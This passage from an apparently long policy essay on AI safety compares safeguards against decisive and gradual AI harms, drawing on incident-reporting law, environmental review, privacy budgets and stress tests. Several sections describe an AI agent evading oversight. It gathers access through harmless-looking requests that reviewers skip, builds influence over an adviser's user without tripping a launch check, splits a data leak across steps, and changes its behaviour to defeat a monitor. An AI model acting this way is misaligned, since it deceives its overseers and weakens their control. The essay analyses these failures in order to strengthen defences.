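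EU law is more likely to count the injuries. Under the AI Act, a single death or serious harm to one person's health is a "serious incident", even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. Under the code, a company has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, counted from when it learns of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. But for any one of the 220,000 victims, the chance that they would have escaped harm without the model is only 20,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 9 percent. A company could therefore be confident of the total harm its model caused without having good reason to suspect the model in any particular case.

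| Rule or policy | What it counts | Would it register the 20,000 injuries? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No |
| EU "serious incident" | Includes one death or one case of serious harm to health | Only if the company links the model to particular cases |
| EU "systemic risk" | Significant effects on society, with no fixed number | Possibly, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
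| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, in the categories it tracks | No, because mistaken health advice is not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For manipulation, severe harm over many interactions | Only if the model manipulates people |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, directly caused by a model | Probably not, because the link is indirect |

Other laws might still apply. The victims could sue, or the FTC could treat the advice as an unfair business practice. But either would probably come after the harm, whereas safety frameworks are supposed to make companies look for danger beforehand.

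### The American rule on cumulative environmental effects

For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, US environmental rules counted cumulative harm, unlike the single-incident laws. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to include cumulative effects, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

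An agency considering a road through a marsh had to add the road's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. Nor could it make a large project look insignificant by dividing it into small parts. Both rules made agencies consider combined effects, which Odum thought officials had neglected as the marshes disappeared.

Courts enforced the rule. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected the government's environmental assessments for two timber sales in an Oregon watershed because they had not adequately examined the combined effects of the four sales planned there. But the rule required only a study, so an agency could describe serious cumulative damage and still approve the project.

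Critics argued that the rule made reviews long and unpredictable. Agencies had to decide how far back to look, how large an area to cover and which future projects were foreseeable, and opponents could sue over each choice. Agencies often responded by studying more than they needed to. The council found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Those figures cover the whole review, so they do not show how much of the time or length came from analyzing cumulative effects.

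The first Trump administration deleted the definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the council announced it would withdraw all its regulations under the Act, and the withdrawal took effect that April. In May, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. Agencies must still consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project they are reviewing.

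### Should the law require a single incident?

A single-incident definition gives developers a clear duty because they can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and they usually know when a reportable incident has happened. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, but a slow loss of skill has no such date.

Deleting "single incident" would also make the threshold far too low. A model with 100 million users would pass 50 injuries if about one user in two million were injured. Without the limits on the model's conduct, almost any popular product could qualify. A total can also be misleading unless it includes benefits. If the health model's advice prevented 30,000 other injuries of similar severity, withdrawing it would leave people worse off overall.

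Causation is harder to prove for cumulative harm. In an ordinary American injury case, a victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and a 9 percent chance is far too low. Courts have sometimes relaxed related rules. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, recover damages from manufacturers according to market share, even if they could not identify which company had made the pills. But the women still had to show that the drug had caused their injuries, and no individual victim of the health model could show that the model had caused theirs.

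These arguments are weaker against covering patient accumulation. Courts already deal with fraud schemes made of many small acts, so California could have kept "scheme, or course of conduct" without making developers responsible for every social trend. The phrase would have covered the agent that stole $20 at a time, whose thefts have one source and can be added up in dollars.

For unplanned harm, the problem of proof matters more in a lawsuit than in a disclosure law. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. A similar law could require the health model's developer to estimate how many extra injuries its advice causes, without identifying the victims or paying them damages. The law would need to specify the kind of injury, the group of users and the period, as aggregation rules in financial law do for money, to avoid the open-ended studies that environmental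 agencies had to write. Developers would still have to estimate how many injuries would have happened without the model, and several companies' models might have advised the same person.

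## Which safeguards protect against both routes

Most safeguards protect against one route but leave a gap on the other. Where the gap lies depends largely on whether people check a single act, a series of acts or what the acts have added up to. Suppose a company learned that its health model was causing 20,000 extra injuries a year. Blocking dangerous answers would not prevent them, because each answer is only slightly too reassuring. The company would have to correct the model's average advice, but that would not stop an AI agent from releasing a pathogen.

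### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network. These tests are most useful against decisive acts, which usually take rare skill. AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two later OpenAI models. But ability tests don't predict what a model will do. They also give little warning that a model might patiently accumulate small acts, because a step such as asking for a staff rota takes no special skill. Unplanned harm depends on how many people use a model and what they stop doing for themselves, which nobody can measure before release.

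*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models a person who follows an AI adviser's suggestions some fraction of the time and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. An inspector checks at launch that this fraction is low. Each later message can raise it slightly, so the adviser can gain great influence without ever sending a message that breaks the inspector's rule. The paper proves that no such check can guarantee a useful limit on the person's eventual loss unless it also accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans.

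### Limits on access

Limits on access are among the strongest safeguards against a decisive act, provided people know in advance which systems are dangerous. An agent without access to a laboratory's equipment can't use it to release a pathogen, whatever its skill or goals. The best evidence for these limits is the record of nuclear locks and the two-person rule, though that record covers only closely guarded weapons.

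Protection against patient accumulation depends on whether a company reviews each request or everything the agent holds. Expiry dates on permissions can help. If each permission lasts 60 days and an agent obtains one every 20 days, it never holds more than three at a time, so it can't get the five it needs to control the company's servers. But the agent will ask for renewals, and the method fails if managers grant them automatically.

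Access limits reduce unplanned harm only if they apply to a whole kind of work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets. They expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might also fall behind the others.

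### Reviewing one action or a whole run

A reviewer who approves or blocks each action can stop a recognisable decisive act, but will miss harm spread over many small acts. Reviewers also get worse as requests multiply. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of its drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, and a doctor who has correctly dismissed hundreds of them may also dismiss an important one.

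Requiring approval for more requests can make a system less safe. Suppose a reviewer stops 90 percent of dangerous requests when handling 50 a day, but only 40 percent when handling 500. If the 50 riskiest-looking requests include 80 percent of the dangerous ones, reviewing only those would stop 72 percent of all dangerous requests, while reviewing all 500 would stop 40 percent. But an agent that gathers access through harmless-looking requests could then avoid review, since nobody would check the other 450. The company could partly address this by also reviewing a few of those at random.

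Judging each action separately can also hide harm that comes from a sequence. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A 5 percent limit on the share of harmful steps would allow one harmful step in every 20-step run, even if every run ended in a leak. They tested this kind of limit on 984 recorded runs from each of two small models. At three of the four settings they highlight, between 13 and 23 percent of runs were harmful, the same share as with no safeguard.

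The alternative method tracks harm across each whole run. It uses past runs to decide when to stop an agent, so that the expected share of runs with any listed harm stays within a chosen limit. In the tests, the average share stayed within the limit, but the method stopped almost every run under the strictest limits.

This method suits moderate harms better than catastrophes. With n past runs, the lowest limit it can guarantee without stopping everything is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 recorded runs. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a patient agent could violate that assumption by changing its behaviour. Because the limit applies to each run, a 1 percent limit still allows an expected 1,000 harmful runs in 100,000.

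### How a privacy budget limits a total

Statistical agencies have a well-developed method, called differential privacy, for limiting harm across a series of releases. A single published table may reveal almost nothing about any one person, but someone who combines enough tables can work out private details. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each answer. The agency chooses a number, ε, for each query, and the noise ensures that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1.

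When an agency answers two queries, the factors multiply, so the exponents add:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

By the same reasoning, k queries that each leak at most ε leak at most kε in total. An agency with a total budget of 1 can answer ten queries at 0.1 each, or 100 at 0.01, and then has to stop. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up a sum of money.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) proves that a running total remains valid even if the questioner chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The limit thus holds against someone who deliberately plans a series of queries as well as against people who combine tables innocently. It also covers a single large leak, because the system refuses any query that could leak more than the limit still allows. Both protections depend on the agency counting the worst possible leak before it answers, rather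 than the harm already done.

This protection makes the published figures less accurate. For a simple count, the typical error is about 14 people when ε is 0.1 and about 141 when it is 0.01, which hardly matters for a city but makes a village's figures useless. National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports that in 2019 the US Census Bureau showed users a trial version with budgets of 4 for data on people and 2 for data on housing. Users found large errors for small places and groups. For the 2020 data used to draw voting districts, the bureau raised the budgets to 17.14 and 2.47, a total of 19.61.

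The Census Bureau (2021) still refused requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks. But a total budget of 19.61 allows a factor of about 330 million, which is a very weak limit. The actual protection may be much stronger, though the National Academies report notes that the level of protection is hard to determine at such high settings. An AI company that set a risk budget would face similar pressure from customers to raise it.

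### Which AI harms fit a budget

A budget of this kind needs a worst-case amount for each act, a rule for adding the amounts, and a record of every act. Within one company, budgets for money and computing time meet these conditions. A company could limit an agent's total spending to $10,000 a month, whether it made one purchase or a thousand.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) consider answers that look harmless separately but together reveal dangerous knowledge that developers want to withhold. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for what they reveal in combination. That term is zero only under certain conditions, so developers can't always limit the total leak by adding up the limits for each answer.

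This protection also makes a model less useful. In one method that Glukhov and colleagues propose, the model withholds answers at random. If an answer could leak as much as 1 unit and the limit is 0.01, the model would answer only 1 percent of the time. A person with ten accounts could also extract up to ten times the limit unless the company linked the accounts, and could get more from a rival company's model, which would have its own limit.

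A budget that adds up the harm from each step will miss some harms, because no step is harmful on its own. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm "compositional" when every step is lawful and necessary to the outcome, but only the whole chain hurts anyone. For example, a cancer clinic's AI system might share appointment times with a car park, which sells its records to a data broker, which sells them to a patient's employer. A reviewer at any one company would find no harm to count against the budget.

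Dividing a risk budget among parts of a system can fail for a similar reason. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate limits for the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and models. It notes that these limits guarantee a safe total only if they leave room for any extra risk that the separate estimates miss. The total may also stay within budget even though one part exceeds its limit, because another part is below its own.

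Human influence is the hardest to budget. A government could cap the share of an agency's decisions that AI makes, but that share is a poor measure of how important those decisions are. In the advice model, a cap on how often a person follows the AI limits part of the loss. But if each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, the proof gives a useful guarantee only when the cap is below 5 percent.

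*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* also considers erasing the adviser's influence at regular intervals, such as by wiping its memory of the user. In one example, an adviser that encourages dependence loses 0.1 units of approval now and gains 0.01 in each later round, with the same 5 percent discount. The gains exceed the loss only after 15 later rounds, so the adviser's best strategy is to encourage dependence in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. Shorter sessions remove the incentive, but neither they nor the cap can undo bad decisions the person has already made or restore skills lost through disuse.

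### Shutdown, incident reports and audits

Shutdown can limit the damage from a faulty or hostile system if people act fast enough. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty software. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $400 million. Shutdown works against a patient agent only if the owner can find every copy of the agent and any changes it made to its successors. Shutdown is a poor remedy for unplanned harm, because institutions that have lost the ability to work without AI can't safely switch it off.

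Incident reports cover harm that someone has noticed. They come too late to stop a decisive act, but near misses can prompt better safeguards, as nuclear accidents did before the 1968 limits. Pooled reports can also expose a series of small harms, as complaints did in the card fraud. But slow losses, such as a decline in junior hiring, go unreported.

Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak, hoping for an accident that would lead to a ban on dangerous AI, would be using the victims as a means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban without being catastrophic itself.

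Outside auditors can measure what has accumulated, for example by working out what an agent's permissions allow it to do in combination, so audits are better suited to detecting accumulation than a sudden act between two visits. Experience with fraud suggests we should expect only modest results. In its 2024 study of 1,921 fraud cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external audits had uncovered 3 percent and tips 43 percent. Most financial audits check samples of records and are not designed to find every fraud, so an audit aimed at accumulated access might do better. An auditor who sees only one company's records would still miss harm spread across many companies.

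### Keeping people able to work without AI

Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout quickly because they could still close the breakers by hand. Being able to operate systems manually protects against all three kinds of harm. It limits the damage from an attack, makes it easier to remove an agent that has gathered too much access, and preserves a capacity that institutions might otherwise lose without anyone planning it. It would not stop a pathogen, but hospitals that could work without AI would cope better if an outbreak came with computer failures.

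Keeping people who can do the work without AI can be cheap where few are needed. If 40 engineers who can restart a region's grid each cost $200,000 a year, the total is $8 million, or $1.60 for each of five million residents. Keeping enough people for every office, court and hospital would cost far more, and organisations that didn't pay for this would gain an advantage over competitors that did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in key sectors. Staff would also need regular practice, which they could get during mandatory breaks in the use of AI agents.

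Institutions can test this ability under pressure to find out whether it would be enough. Vredenburgh proposes bank stress tests as a model. Regulators imagine a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculate whether each bank could survive it. In 2009, US regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The tests measured a stock, the banks' capital.

Stress tests can miss risks that their scenarios leave out. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test mainly checked whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia had trouble borrowing the money it needed to keep operating.

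In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of market shocks caused by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports a concern that many firms' systems could make the same decision at once. If 20 firms' systems would each sell $1 billion of shares when prices fell by 5 percent, a joint test would show $20 billion of sales, while a test of one firm would show only $1 billion.

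*House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) reports that the committee found the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific market or cyber stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Tests would be harder to design outside finance, without a figure like a bank's capital, but a regulator could extend a drill in working without AI from one hospital to every hospital in a region.

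### Would solving alignment cover both routes?

If alignment training worked perfectly, a model would have no hidden plan, so it would neither seize power in one act nor gradually accumulate it for itself. The evidence that current methods achieve this is incomplete, because good behaviour in tests can't rule out a hidden plan and MONA removes only one source of such plans.

People could also misuse a perfectly obedient AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if AI became powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever controlled an aligned system could use it to do so. Such a system might gradually accumulate access on its owner's behalf. An AI system that refused such orders would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which orders it should refuse.

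Unplanned harm is a different problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its users ask. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects trustworthy AI to help people respond in time. It adds that human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a better system could be a grave mistake.

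Good advice has limits as a safeguard. Suppose ten companies can each save $2 million by replacing their emergency staff with AI, but each replacement adds $0.5 million to the expected losses of each of the ten companies from future failures. A company that replaces its staff is $1.5 million better off than if it had kept them, whatever the others do. But if all ten replace their staff, each saves $2 million and takes on $5 million in expected losses.

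An honest adviser could explain all this, but each company would still gain by replacing its own staff. The companies need an agreement, which AI could help them write and monitor. That might work for ten companies with a regulator to enforce it. It would probably be harder among rival countries. Governments have had good scientific advice on climate change for decades and still haven't cut emissions nearly enough.

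Alignment is not enough by itself, but it would make several other remedies more effective. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with faster competitors. These delegates would have to give advice while people could still act on it, and people who relied on that advice for everything could lose the skills needed to act on it.

### Central oversight, local monitoring and their conflicts

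Kasirzadeh proposes a tiered system that combines two forms of oversight, one for each route. For decisive risk, central bodies would monitor the development of advanced AI, enforce strict rules and coordinate emergency responses, much as governments try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system.

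This division fits the evidence well, but both levels could miss slow accumulation. If an agent gained one useful permission in each of five sectors, each sector's monitor would see one ordinary request, while the central body might be watching only how companies developed new models. The monitors would have to record which model made each request and assign someone to combine the records. Someone would also need authority to act on the result, because a report alone would not reduce the dependence of a thousand offices that had come to rely too much on AI.

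An agency that could approve, stop or operate every advanced AI system would create its own danger, because a dictator or a hostile AI agent would have a strong reason to take it over. Governments could reduce this danger by letting the agency stop systems but not operate them, and by requiring a court to review its orders. Even then, the agency could favour one company by stopping its rivals' systems.

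Measures against slow harm can concentrate power too. Developers might train models to challenge users' false beliefs so that people don't end up in separate versions of reality. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people worried about gradual disempowerment might also object to letting developers override what users want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar conflict in government. If the state controls AI's influence on culture, it gains power over how citizens understand the world. If citizens gain more power over the state, any AI system that shapes their opinions gains more influence over government.

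### The safeguards compared

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested any of the safeguards against an AI catastrophe.

| Safeguard | What people check | Decisive act | Patient accumulation | Unplanned harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | One model's abilities | Good if the act takes rare skill | Weak | Very weak |
| Limits on access | Each request, or all permissions together | Good if people know which systems are dangerous | Good only if someone reviews the whole set | Weak, unless laws cover whole kinds of work |
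| Review of single actions | One act | Good for recognisable acts, until reviewers tire | Weak | Very weak |
| Shutdown | Systems now running | Partial, if faster than the damage | Partial, if the owner can find every copy | Weak once people depend on AI |
| Incident reporting | Harm that someone notices | Helps only through near misses | Partial, if someone pools the reports | Partial, for visible harm |
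| Alignment training | Behaviour in training and tests | Good if it works, except against misuse | Good if it works, except against misuse | Weak alone, though honest advice could help |
| Outside audit | The stock, at intervals | Weak between audits | Partial | Partial, if it covers many organisations |
| Caps on totals | A running total | Good only if each act's worst cost counts in advance | Good for money and computing, weak for influence | Partial, if one cap covers everyone |
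| Ability to work without AI | Remaining staff and skills | Limits some damage, but does not stop a pathogen | Partial, by making the agent easier to remove | Good, but costly |
| Stress tests | How a whole system copes with a shock | Reveal weak points in advance | Partial, by revealing dependence on one agent | Promising, but little used outside finance |
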